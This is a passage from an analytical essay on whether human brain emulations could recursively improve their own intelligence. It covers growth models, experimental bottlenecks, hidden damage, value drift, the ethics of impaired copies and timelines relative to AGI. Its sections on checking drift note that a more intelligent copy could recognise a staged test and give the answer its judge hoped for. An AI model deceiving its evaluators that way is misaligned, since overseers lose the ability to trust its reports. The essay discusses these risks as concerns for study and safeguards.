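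Chalmers concludes that emulation alone wouldn't produce minds more intelligent than people and that some other method would be needed. He thinks emulation could help in at least three ways. Fast emulations or large groups of them could do the research, people could modify emulated brains, and experiments on emulations could teach researchers enough about thinking to build a more intelligent mind. Only modification would raise the emulation's own intelligence, and the evidence on larger brains, genes and drugs suggests that most single changes would raise it slightly, if at all.

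For these gains to compound, greater intelligence must also make a system better at increasing intelligence. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that a system's ability to design intelligent systems grows in proportion to its own intelligence. He sees several ways it could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent minds might not be better designers. The returns might also diminish, so that a 10 percent gain leads to a gain of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Even if that series continued forever, the total gain would be only about 21 percent.

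Percentages of intelligence are hard to interpret, however. Someone who scores 110 on an IQ test isn't 10 percent more intelligent than someone who scores 100, because IQ scores only show how people rank against each other. Chalmers admits that the argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another. An emulation's owners may find it more useful to measure how long each further gain takes to find.

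The proportionality thesis is doubtful for an emulation that improves by blind selection, because greater intelligence doesn't by itself shorten the tests or improve the random changes. A more intelligent emulation running the project would speed up the search only if it could propose better changes or design better tests, and that depends on what it understands about its own brain.

### Naam's shrinking gains

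Naam uses a short calculation to argue that self-improvement would soon run out. Suppose a team builds an AI with twice the team's intelligence. He calculates that this AI could design one about 40 percent more intelligent than itself, which could then design one 19 percent more intelligent than itself. Each growth factor is the square root of the one before, so all the gains after the first doubling multiply to 2 (√2 × √√2 × … = 2), and intelligence levels off at four times that of the original team.

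These numbers follow from treating intelligence as what Naam calls an "N²" problem, in which designing a mind of ability N takes N² units of work. The team, with ability 1, does 4 units to design a mind of ability 2. That mind does 8 units in the same time, enough to design a mind of ability √8, or 2.83. The next does 11.3 units and designs a mind of ability 3.36. A mind of ability 4 does 16 units, which is only enough to design another mind of ability 4.

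The calculation depends on each generation starting from nothing, but engineers normally build on what their predecessors made. Going from ability 2 to ability 3 would then take 5 units (9 − 4) instead of 9. The mind of ability 2 would design one of 3.46, which would design one of 5.09, which would design one of 6.80. The gains still shrink as percentages, from 73 to 47 to 34 percent, but ability keeps rising by between 1 and 2 each generation without reaching a ceiling.

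Naam also assumes that every generation has the same amount of time. Even if each generation starts from nothing, having four times as long would raise the ceiling from 4 to 16. Running faster could provide that extra time.

Naam took the assumption that difficulty grows as N² from chemistry, where the computing needed by even the fastest approximate methods grows with the square of the size of the problem. Nobody has measured how the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the mind's ability. Naam says there is no takeoff unless the difficulty grows linearly or almost linearly. That holds if a mind twice as able does twice as much useful work. But if it did four times as much, because it had ideas that would never occur to less able minds, even an N² problem would allow one doubling after another. The calculation therefore shows only that recursive self-improvement could fade.

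Naam supports the calculation with the example of Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors. Those processors help to design the next ones, yet the time it took for performance to double stayed roughly constant. In the 2008 debate, Hanson used the similar example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who in the 1960s led a team that built computer tools to help it build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, which no small team could supply.

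These examples are good evidence that a feedback loop doesn't have to explode. They are less informative about emulations, because Intel's processors improved much faster than the people who designed them. A faster chip shortens a simulation but doesn't give an engineer more time to work. Even the constant rate of progress required a growing workforce. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and other economists estimated that doubling the density of chips took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Ideas had become harder to find, as Naam would expect, and the industry had compensated by adding researchers. With emulations, better code could supply those extra researchers.

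### When research feeds on itself

Economists have a standard model for this, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI research. Let A be the level of the technology, such as how many emulated researchers a given amount of hardware can run. Let L be the amount of research effort. The improvement made in a short time is then proportional to

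L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β describes how much harder each improvement becomes as the technology advances. If β is 0, the same researchers always improve the technology at the same percentage rate. If β is 1, that rate halves each time A doubles.

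When people do the research, L doesn't depend on A. But if emulated researchers do it on a fixed amount of hardware, L rises in proportion to A, and the formula becomes

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ−β)

where k is a constant that depends on the amount of hardware and the quality of the researchers. Gains speed up if λ is greater than β, since extra researchers then more than make up for the harder problems. If λ is less than β, growth slows. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, as the table shows for a first doubling that takes a year.

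| λ − β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| +0.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

In the bottom row, A would become infinite after about three years and five months. Nothing real becomes infinite, so some limit has to change the exponents before then. If each generation builds on the last, Naam's N² problem has a λ of 1 and a β of 2, so each doubling would take twice as long as the one before.

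In this model, ten times as much hardware would not turn steady doubling into an immediate explosion, although Shulman's post says it would. More hardware increases k but does not change λ − β. If λ is 1, ten times the hardware makes every doubling ten times quicker, but the new doubling time stays constant. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise says that higher research productivity can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying.

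For people living through the growth, k might matter more than the exponents. If the first doubling took a week and λ − β were −0.5, each doubling would take longer than the last, but ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would still take only about 75 weeks.

Copies may be a poor way to increase research effort. Sandberg suspects that 10,000 people working on AI for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working for ten, because insights come in sequence and researchers have to wait for the results of one experiment before planning the next. If λ were 0.5, the larger group would achieve in one year what the smaller group would achieve in about three. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay about AI research, similarly predicts more waste and repetition as developers add more artificial workers to a problem. Copies of one engineer might be especially repetitive, since they would all begin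 with the same knowledge and first ideas, though training them in different fields would help.

### Estimates from AI research

Nobody can measure λ and β for emulations, but researchers have tried to estimate their ratio, r = λ/β, for AI software. Gains speed up if r is greater than 1. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI systems do the research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) compares estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges also extend below it, and the data on research effort and results are poor.

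These estimates may also be too favourable. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that its simple model counts only thinking as research effort. If progress also depends on experiments, and better software doesn't much reduce the resources those experiments need, the model overstates the chance of an explosion. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, say they don't put much faith in their specific numbers. A reader's comment on the same paper complains that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five laboratory employees.

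Cunningham and colleagues break the feedback in AI research into three links. One is the return to research, which they set at 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing to train an equally capable model. Another link is the effect of better algorithms on what models can do. When efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7, a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, rises by about 6.5 points.

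The remaining quantity to estimate is how much research effort rises when models improve by one point. For AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing, each point has to add at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with the gains from Anthropic's models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point, which is below the 15 percent threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

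This result depends on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, the return to research becomes 2.1 instead of 1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would exceed it. Two of these researchers call the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026), a group that measures the abilities of AI systems. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and that the most uncertain link is the extent to which better models speed up the discovery of better algorithms.

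The figures for AI don't transfer directly to emulations, partly because A can stand for two things. If A is the efficiency of the code that runs an emulation, the model fits quite well. Programmers can test that code by comparing outputs, and any computing power they save can run more copies. The savings are limited because the computer must still do the calculations that the mind depends on. Cunningham and colleagues note a similar limit in AI, where a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

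If A is the intelligence of each emulation, there are more reasons to expect gains to fade. In Fisher's geometric model, each round of selection covers a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the best setting, so it achieves less than the round before. Improvements compound only if each gain in intelligence speeds up the search enough to outweigh the added difficulty of finding the next one. Redesigning the brain's circuits could allow further gains, but would probably require understanding how they function.

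Progress on A in one sense might not bring progress in the other. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help researchers improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which affect the rest of the economy, and show that one can accelerate without the other. Likewise, a team of emulated programmers could become extremely good at making emulations cheaper without becoming much better at neuroscience.

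### Steps that thinking faster doesn't shorten

An emulated programmer could change a synaptic parameter in seconds, but finding out whether the change helped would take much longer. A change to the emulation's rules for slow learning, for example, might show its effects only after months of study. Those months are subjective, so they pass more quickly if the emulation runs faster. Checks in living tissue take months of real time, however fast the emulation runs. To learn how a type of synapse responds to a change over several weeks, researchers have to keep real cells alive for those weeks.

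Suppose that one round of improvement takes 24 months at human speed: 12 months to design the change and write the code, 9 months to test the altered mind, and 3 months to check its synapses against tissue. If all the work except the tissue check runs S times faster, the round takes 3 + 21/S months. The overall speed-up is

1 / (f + (1 − f)/S)

where f is the fixed share of the original time, here 3/24, or one eighth. Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law.

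| Speed of emulated work | Time for one round | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 24 months | 1 |
| 5 times | 7.2 months | 3.3 |
| 100 times | 3.2 months | 7.5 |
| No limit | 3 months | 8 |

At five times human speed, the tissue check already takes more than 40 percent of the round. Running the emulations twenty times faster than that, at 100 times human speed, only slightly more than doubles the rate of improvement.

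More copies could divide the design work among themselves and test many changes at once, but they couldn't shorten nine months of one mind's experience by dividing it up. If a large enough team cut the design time almost to zero, a round would still take 12 months at human speed, or 4.8 months at five times human speed.

Fixed steps also limit how fast gains can compound. In Chalmers's example, each generation takes two years of subjective work and produces a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. If three months of each generation's work can't speed up, the first round takes 24 months, the second 13.5 and the third 8.25. Only three generations then finish within four years, instead of infinitely many, and together they raise intelligence by 33 percent. Later rounds approach three months but never get shorter than that. Intelligence could then grow by at most 46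 percent a year, which would still be extraordinary, but the growth rate would stop rising.

The three months aren't fixed. Researchers could check tissue for the next round while testing the current one, or check many changes together. Owners who cared only about reasoning, not about whether real synapses would behave the same way, could skip the tissue checks. The time for a round would then depend mostly on how fast the emulation could run, which rough estimates for current processors put below ten times human speed. The only other way to save much time would be to test each altered mind for less than nine subjective months, but its owners might then build on a change before its slower effects had appeared.

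## Hidden damage, changed values and consent

Owners who test an altered mind too briefly may build on a change that raised one score but damaged something else. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, from Henry Molaison, a young man with severe epilepsy. The seizures became rarer, and Molaison's IQ score rose from 104 before the operation to 112 two years later. But for the rest of his life he could form almost no new lasting memories, a loss that his IQ score did not reveal.

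An IQ test takes an hour or two and includes no questions about the previous week, so it can't reveal this kind of damage. Months of testing would reveal it only if somebody thought to check for it. A change could also affect an emulation's mood, judgement or motives without changing its answers to puzzles.

### Abilities that nobody tests

Selection makes hidden damage likely. In the earlier example, random changes lowered reasoning by 5 points on average, and choosing the best of 100 copies added about 6 points, for a gain of 1. Suppose the same changes also lower memory by 5 points on average, with the same spread, and nobody tests memory. The winner's expected change in memory is then

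change in memory = −5 + 6ρ

where ρ is the correlation, across the copies, between the effects on reasoning and the effects on memory. If ρ is 0, the winner reasons 1 point better and remembers 5 points worse. Ten such rounds would add 10 points to reasoning and take 50 from memory. Memory escapes harm only if ρ is at least 0.83.

Data on people suggest that ρ might be well above zero. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) mentions a finding that one general factor accounts for over 58 percent of the genetic variation across seven cognitive tests. If all seven depend on it equally, any two have a genetic correlation of about 0.58, which would cut the loss of memory to about 1.5 points a round. But that figure comes from gene variants already filtered by natural selection, and random edits may behave differently. There is also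 little reason to expect kindness or patience to rise with reasoning.

The owners could test many more abilities, but they would get more false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, a harmless change has a 64 percent chance of failing at least one. A threshold of 0.25 percent for each test would reduce that chance to about 5 percent, but reliably detecting a one-point loss would then take 76 pairs of runs instead of 40.

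### How sensitive people are to small molecular changes

The 2026 forum analysis that estimated an emulation's running costs also argues that the slow rules for learning are sensitive to molecular detail, citing antidepressants, benzodiazepines, a variant of the *COMT* gene, and sleep loss as examples. According to the analysis, an emulation with slightly wrong slow rules would resemble a person on long-term medication who is recognisably the same but has altered learning, emotions and personality. The evidence for these examples varies greatly in strength.

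The evidence is strongest for benzodiazepines. These drugs make one type of receptor respond more to GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. Patients who take the benzodiazepine midazolam before an operation often remember nothing of conversations they had while awake, and doctors rely on this effect. The evidence of lasting harm is weaker. In 2018 Crowe and Stranks pooled studies of long-term users and found lower scores on several kinds of test, including some in people who had stopped taking the drug. But the anxiety and insomnia that benzodiazepines treat can also lower scores.

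According to the forum analysis, the fast rules of signalling are much more robust, because patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can still think and speak. Benzodiazepines don't fit this view well, because they can impair memory formation by acting on a receptor that works within milliseconds. So a small error in a fast rule could also stop an emulation from forming memories.

Sleep loss has large effects on some abilities and almost none on others. In 2010 Lim and Dinges combined 70 studies of people who had gone without sleep for up to two days. Lapses of attention worsened by 0.78 standard deviations, but the accuracy of reasoning fell by only 0.13, which could have been chance. A later meta-analysis by Newbury and colleagues found that losing sleep before learning something lowered memory for it by about 0.6 standard deviations. A reasoning test, which the owners would probably use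 for selection, is therefore one of the worst ways to detect sleep loss.

Antidepressants have subtler effects. In a 2023 trial by Langley and colleagues, 66 healthy volunteers took either escitalopram, which raises serotonin, or a placebo for at least three weeks. The groups didn't differ significantly in memory or mental flexibility, but the volunteers on escitalopram responded less to rewards and penalties while learning. This was a single, fairly small trial. In people with depression, hundreds of trials show a real but modest benefit, which usually takes weeks to build up. A forty-hour test of an emulation could miss a change this slow.

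The *COMT* result has weakened the most. The gene encodes an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, and a common variant makes the enzyme considerably less active by changing one of its amino acids. In 2001 Egan and colleagues found that this variant accounted for 4 percent of the variance in one kind of error on a card-sorting test. Linssen and Koene still use *COMT* as an example of a gene that affects working memory. But in 2008 Barnett and colleagues pooled the available studies and found little or no effect on card sorting or working memory, and a difference in IQ of only 0.06 standard deviations, or about one point.

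The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. The brain tolerates a large change to one enzyme very well, but a drug acting on one receptor can stop it from storing memories. People with the *COMT* variant have had it since conception, so their brains had years to adjust. A sudden change to an adult emulation might do more harm. Krzanowski and Krzanowski argue that researchers treat mental disorders in emulations as a marginal issue and should make them a central one.

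### Value drift and slow rounds

The 2016 proposal to improve emulations with evolutionary algorithms acknowledges that this could change what they want. People don't understand the brain well enough to select for intelligence without also changing the emulations' values, a side effect called value drift. A careless project could therefore produce a mind far more intelligent than any human, with goals that nobody chose.

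According to the proposal, the danger should shrink if the emulation survives the early rounds. The improved mind should eventually be able to work out how to improve itself further without much more drift. The proposed remedy is to leave long gaps between rounds, so that each improved mind has time to study the procedure and make it safer. Alternatively, the project could stop when its emulations were only slightly more intelligent than people and have them design a safe artificial intelligence from scratch.

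If each improved mind halves the drift caused by the next round, the total drift will stay below twice that of the first round, because 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on never reaches 2. But this requires each mind to be much better at brain science than the one before. With a gain of one IQ point a round, the second mind would hardly be more capable than the first, and gaining one standard deviation would take 15 rounds. Early on, a long gap between rounds mostly provides more time for research, which the original emulation could have done before anyone changed it.

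The proposal also assumes that partly corrupted values would usually lead to a partly good outcome. A reader objected that a mind could lose its compassion but keep its cruelty or its desire for power. The contributor replied that dropping a goal is much worse than changing the weight given to each goal, because a powerful mind can often satisfy several goals at once. This distinction is useful, but random edits could cause either kind of change. In one form of frontotemporal dementia, people often lose empathy early on while their memory remains fairly good, so compassion can fail separately from other abilities.

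### When the checker has changed too

Whether slow rounds work depends on whether each checker compares the new mind with its immediate predecessor or with the original. Suppose every round shifts the emulation's values by one unit, and each check reverses half of the difference it finds. After 100 rounds, the distance from the original's values would be roughly as follows for each comparison.

| Method of checking | Shifts in random directions | Shifts in the same direction |
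|---|---|---|
| No checks | 10 units | 100 units |
| Each version compared with the one before | 5 units | 50 units |
| Each version compared with the original | 0.6 units | 1 unit |

Checking each new version against its predecessor only slows the drift in values, because each checker accepts whatever its predecessors let through, while checking against the original stops the drift from building up. The calculation holds only if someone can measure the difference in values and reverse part of it without losing the gain in intelligence, and nobody knows how to do either for a brain.

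A mind that has changed is also a biased judge of the change. In an online discussion of *A world of competing human emulations is a world I would actually want to live in*, one participant says that people usually endorse the way their values change over time. Another replies that this is mostly a tautology, because people judge the change by the values they have after it. The same commenter could imagine drifting over hundreds of years into someone their present self would find horrifying, even though that future self might be entirely content.

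Damage to judgement can go unnoticed too. In a 2003 experiment by Van Dongen and colleagues, people who slept six hours or less a night for two weeks got steadily worse at tests of attention and memory but reported feeling only slightly sleepy. An emulation whose judgement had declined in this way could honestly report that it was fine.

The owners can avoid this problem by saving the unaltered original and restoring it whenever they need it to judge an altered copy. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how people could examine a copy's loyalties with exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of its software. The original could put an altered copy through the same temptation a hundred times without the copy remembering any earlier attempt.

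This should work well while the copy is only slightly more intelligent than its judge. It becomes less reliable as the gap grows, because a much more intelligent copy could recognise a staged situation and give the answer the judge hoped for. The original is therefore most useful in early rounds, and later checks would have to rely on intermediate versions that may have drifted themselves. Using several intermediate versions, made by different routes, would help because they are less likely to share the same fault.

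Shulman also suggests replacing each copy after a short period of work with a fresh one from the same saved state, before experience can change its values. This prevents drift caused by experience, but not changes in values caused by the alteration, which every fresh copy has from the start. It also erases anything the copy has learned, including anything it discovered about its own brain and didn't write down.

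Slow rounds would be hard to maintain in a competitive industry. Shulman warns that if some changes raise productivity but also the risk of insanity or altered values, competition could force everyone to adopt them. In the earlier example, a round took 24 months, nine of them spent testing the altered mind. A rival that tested for only one month would finish a round in 16 months and complete nine rounds while the careful project completed six. The 2016 proposal therefore concludes that emulation technology should either be heavily regulated or belong to a monopoly.

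Who gets scanned also matters. According to the proposal, the first volunteers will probably be unusually tolerant of risk, because scanning is likely to destroy the brain. Those who then experiment on themselves will be people who aren't horrified by making broken copies. People with either trait might also be careless about value drift. One reader suggested scanning cryopreserved brains instead, which would remove the need for a living volunteer willing to risk death, but people who choose to have their brains frozen aren't a random sample either.

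### What fidelity tests could detect

Linssen and Koene propose a set of tests for an emulation's fidelity, meaning how closely it corresponds to the person it came from. Some would compare the activity of its neurons with recordings, looking at firing rates, the intervals between spikes, and how synchronized the firing is. These comparisons can reveal errors in the software as well as in the scan. For example, neurons can fire together when they shouldn't if the program's time steps are too long.

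Other tests would measure behaviour. The emulation might have to say whether a letter matches the one shown three letters earlier, work out a sorting rule that keeps changing, retell a story, or recall events from its own life. Linssen and Koene would add tests of social understanding and of the person's professional skills. They want the scores to measure how closely the emulation matches the person, not how well it performs. An emulation of someone with dyslexia would fail if it read fluently.

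By that standard, every successful improvement counts as a failure of fidelity. The tests can still help if the owners decide in advance which abilities should change and which should not. They would want the emulation to do better on reasoning problems while still recognising its friends, keeping its promises and remembering its childhood. Any unexpected difference would be a reason to investigate.

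It isn't always clear which traits belong on which list. Someone who reasons better ought to abandon some mistaken beliefs, and may also lose interest in old hobbies or become less patient with bad arguments. The tests could detect these changes but couldn't determine whether they were improvements. Linssen and Koene expect uploading alone to change a person's needs and goals, so they suggest testing the emulation immediately afterwards, before it has time to adapt. The owners would have to wait before testing for harm that takes months to appear.

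Unaltered copies could serve as a comparison. If ten of them lived for nine months in similar surroundings, they would also drift apart, and their differences would show how much change to expect from experience alone. An altered copy that differed from them far more than they differed from each other would be suspect. But at $40,000 an hour, running one emulation for nine months at human speed would cost about $260 million, and running ten would cost about $2.6 billion.

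The neural tests would be harder to use on an improved emulation, because a brain that thinks differently must also have different activity. Linssen and Koene note that researchers can't yet generally interpret a pattern of spikes, so researchers couldn't tell useful differences from harmful ones. Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient for judging fidelity. Test designers have ways to detect exaggerated or inconsistent answers, but they developed these for people, who are no more intelligent than the designers.

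### The impaired copies

Testing alterations thoroughly also means running damaged minds for longer. In the earlier example, about 95 of every 100 altered copies were worse than the original. Shulman likewise expects most experimental changes to leave emulations cognitively impaired or mentally ill, and he says the research would be feasible only if people could delete the failures and reuse the computing power. If the owners tested all 100 copies for nine months to find slow-acting harm, the impaired copies would together live through about 71 years in each round.

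This matters morally if emulations can suffer. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. He told Live Science (*Uploading the Mind*) that people probably won't agree on whether software can suffer and have no easy way to prove it. He would therefore assume that an emulated mouse may feel as much as a living one, and give it virtual painkillers or leave out its pain system. Removing pain from a human emulation would itself alter the mind, with hidden effects.

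Flawed scans could also produce brain-damaged emulations, and Sandberg thinks people would have a duty to care for them. He argues that if it is wrong to let a biological patient die, it is wrong to switch off an emulation in the same condition. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his worry about "a large number of emulation ‘patients’ requiring significant resources" with no realistic chance of a cure.

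Selecting among copies would deliberately create such patients. At $40,000 an hour, running one copy at human speed costs about $350 million a year, so the 95 impaired copies from a single round would cost about $33 billion a year. If ethics committees or courts required keeping them running, selection would be unaffordable. Pausing them would cost only the storage for a few petabytes each, and someone might repair them later. It is much less clear that pausing a mind indefinitely is better for it than deletion.

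In his Edge essay, Moravec expected "ethical hurdles" to slow the use of neural simulations as they approached human scale. That is plausible for universities and public companies, since no ethics committee today would approve an experiment expected to impair 95 percent of its subjects. The hurdles are less likely to stop a secret project or a country that doesn't accept that software can suffer. Strict rules in one place could give the lead to less careful groups elsewhere. The hurdles would also affect selection far more than other research, because an experiment such as switching off one cell type for ten minutes is much less likely to leave a lasting injury.

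### Consent from an emulation that experiments on itself

An emulation might volunteer for these experiments. It could understand the risks better than most patients do, and every copy would remember having agreed. Some philosophers would also deny that deleting a copy is much like death. Shulman compares it to waking up with no memory of the night before, as long as another copy, saved before the experiment, continues to run. He cites a 2009 survey of philosophers in which more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Almost as many took the opposite view.

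If the original is willing, that answers part of the ethical objection, since nobody has forced it into anything. But Sandberg considers it an open question whether an emulation may volunteer for a very painful or lethal experiment knowing that a backup will replace it. According to Live Science, current views on self-experimentation rule this out because some things are never acceptable for the sake of science, though views of acceptable risk have changed over time.

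The harm also falls on the altered copy, not on the original that agreed to the experiment. The copy remembers agreeing, but it may be confused, frightened or in pain, and may no longer want to continue. Human volunteers can normally withdraw from a study at any time. A copy that withdrew would presumably want to go on living, and its owners would then have to look after it. Some copies might be too impaired to decide whether to withdraw.

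Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, adds that no emulation can agree to its own creation. Anyone with access to the computer could alter or erase the emulation, so it would depend on other people as a small child does, possibly for as long as it exists. Chomanski thinks the morality of creating emulations depends on whether institutions can stop people from exploiting that dependence, and favours several competing institutions over a single central one. If an emulation could move to another host, its first host would have less power over it.

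That conflicts with the 2016 proposal, which calls for a monopoly or heavy regulation so that nobody rushes the rounds. A monopoly could keep the rounds slow, but its emulations would have nowhere else to go. It might be possible to have one regulator license changes to minds while many independent companies run the emulations.

Bostrom and Shulman argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that no AI capable of informed consent should have to work without it, but that consent doesn't reliably protect AIs. Someone could design a mind to agree, or an unusually compliant individual could copy itself until its copies formed a large exploited class. They would also avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of their own creation.

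Selection could produce this kind of consent without anyone intending it. Suppose any copy may withdraw, and only those that stay are used to make the next round. Each round would favour copies that object less, whether because they are braver, more obedient, or less able to imagine what might go wrong. After enough rounds, almost every copy might agree to continue. To find out whether the original person would have agreed to the same treatment, the owners would have to restore the original and ask.

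## Whether artificial intelligence would get there first

Even if emulations could improve themselves, they might have little effect, because AI systems may by then reason better, cost less and be easier to alter. Which comes first also affects how emulations would be improved. If the first human emulation runs before AI can do neuroscience, people and emulations will have to find the useful changes themselves, by selection if necessary. If AI comes first, it could study the emulation for them.

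### When a human emulation might exist

Max Schons led the work on the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues. In an essay for Asimov Press, he expects a well-tested emulation of a very small brain, such as a fruit fly's, in three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that works, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later.

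Schons also estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at today's prices. That is more than his budget for the whole emulation, which therefore assumes that scanning will get cheaper. Costs have fallen before, from about $16,500 per reconstructed neuron for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. But mammals' neurons are larger and have more branches, and checking one rodent neuron by hand costs about $1,000. At that price, a human brain would cost $86 trillion. Mapping one for $1 billion would require a price of about a cent per neuron. The largest piece of human brain scanned finely enough to see synapses is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and people have fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

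The 2026 forum analysis that estimated an emulation's running costs also estimates the microscope time needed to scan a human brain. Electron microscopes, which image extremely thin slices, would need about 190,000 microscope-years, at a cost of roughly $100 billion. The main alternative is expansion microscopy, which uses a gel to swell the tissue to about twenty times its normal width so that ordinary light microscopes can make out the synapses. Coloured labels can then show which receptors each synapse has, which electron microscopes mostly can't. At the speed researchers have demonstrated, this method would take 900,000 microscope-years. With optics 56 times faster, it would take 16,000 microscope-years and cost about $4 billion. Microscopes that fast exist, but nobody has yet used them at the resolution needed to trace every neuron, so the $4 billion estimate assumes a system that still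 has to be developed.

Storage would cost a similar amount. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a human scan to produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). The best compression methods shrink such images by a factor of up to 128, which would leave 16 to 22 million terabytes. At a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte a month, storing this much data for a year would cost roughly $4 to $5 billion.

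Forecasts for AI also vary widely. They usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do nearly all the mental work that people do. The forum analysis predicts AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimated that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. Surveys of AI researchers have often given later median dates, near the middle of the century.

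Metaculus's date for AGI is about 15 years before Schons's date for human emulation, while an AGI date near mid-century would put the two close together. But Schons's date is optimistic, and the AI dates are middle estimates. If emulation took even 20 years longer than he hopes, it would come after AGI on all of these forecasts.

AGI could also bring emulation closer. According to the forum analysis, building a human emulation would still take at least about a year if AGI arrived tomorrow. Researchers would have to work out the update rules and test the whole method on a mouse before scanning a person, because scanning destroys the brain and they couldn't go back for anything they had missed. The analysis's estimate falls to six months if everything works the first time and there is about $10 billion for equipment. That seems too optimistic, because scanning a brain in three months would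 take some 64,000 microscopes, and by the analysis's figures the world makes a few hundred suitable research microscopes a year.

Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process so much. The process has dozens of steps that depend on earlier ones, and many involve handling tissue, which can't go faster than the chemistry allows. The disagreement is partly about what kind of AI to expect, since the AI in the forum analysis is a superintelligence with a very large budget. Even so, a year or several years after AGI is a long time if AI keeps improving at its recent pace.

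### What AI developers could take from emulation research

Emulation research could make AGI arrive sooner. Before emulating a human brain, researchers would learn to copy smaller things, such as the behaviour of a single neuron over several days or a patch of cortex that can learn. An opponent of the research argues on an internet forum that AI developers could use each of these long before anyone had emulated a whole person, because a copy can be useful to them without being complete or humane. The opponent would welcome a true human emulation, but thinks that solving between 5 and 95 percent of the problem would do harm, and that a project that makes any progress will most likely stop in that range.

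One reader of the 2016 proposal to improve emulations by selection made a similar argument about data. Before anyone scans an entire human brain, laboratories will have spent decades scanning pieces of brains and recording their activity. Developers could train artificial networks to reproduce that activity, much as they train language models to continue text, and might reach AGI with data from much less than one complete brain. The proposal's author replied that evolution fitted the brain's wiring to real neurons, so it might be of little use with artificial neurons that behave differently, but accepted that training on activity could get around this problem.

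An online discussion, *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, adds that some of the same people will work in both fields. They could use a discovery about the brain with less effort in AI than in an emulation. Someone who learned how a circuit stores a memory could copy the principle with idealised neurons and leave out most of the biology.

Investors are already paying for this kind of research. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a company that wants to develop brain-inspired AI that uses much less power than language models. Its investors valued it at $2.5 billion. According to Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, which relays a report in Wired, Flourish is betting that neuroscientists and AI researchers can uncover that algorithm by working together. The forum analysis puts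 spending on brain emulation at probably a few tens of millions of dollars a year, so Flourish has raised more than a decade's worth. Its funding shows that there is demand for what emulation researchers might find, but not that their findings would produce better AI. It also weakens the case against emulation research somewhat, because a company with this much money might find the algorithm anyway.

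Steven Byrnes, who wants people to reverse-engineer the brain before they emulate it, agrees that a project aimed at full emulation would be dangerous, but he is enthusiastic about mapping the brain's wiring. He thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, which is the part AI developers would want. Studying it requires only a small piece of cortex, and small laboratories have already measured most of what a whole-brain map would show about such a piece. In his view, a whole-brain map would help most with the regions that produce innate drives, such as the hypothalamus. These regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and he estimates that researchers carefully describe about ten of them a year, so describing them all would take centuries. He hopes some of these groups will explain why people can be kind, which would be more useful for making AI safe than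 for making it powerful.

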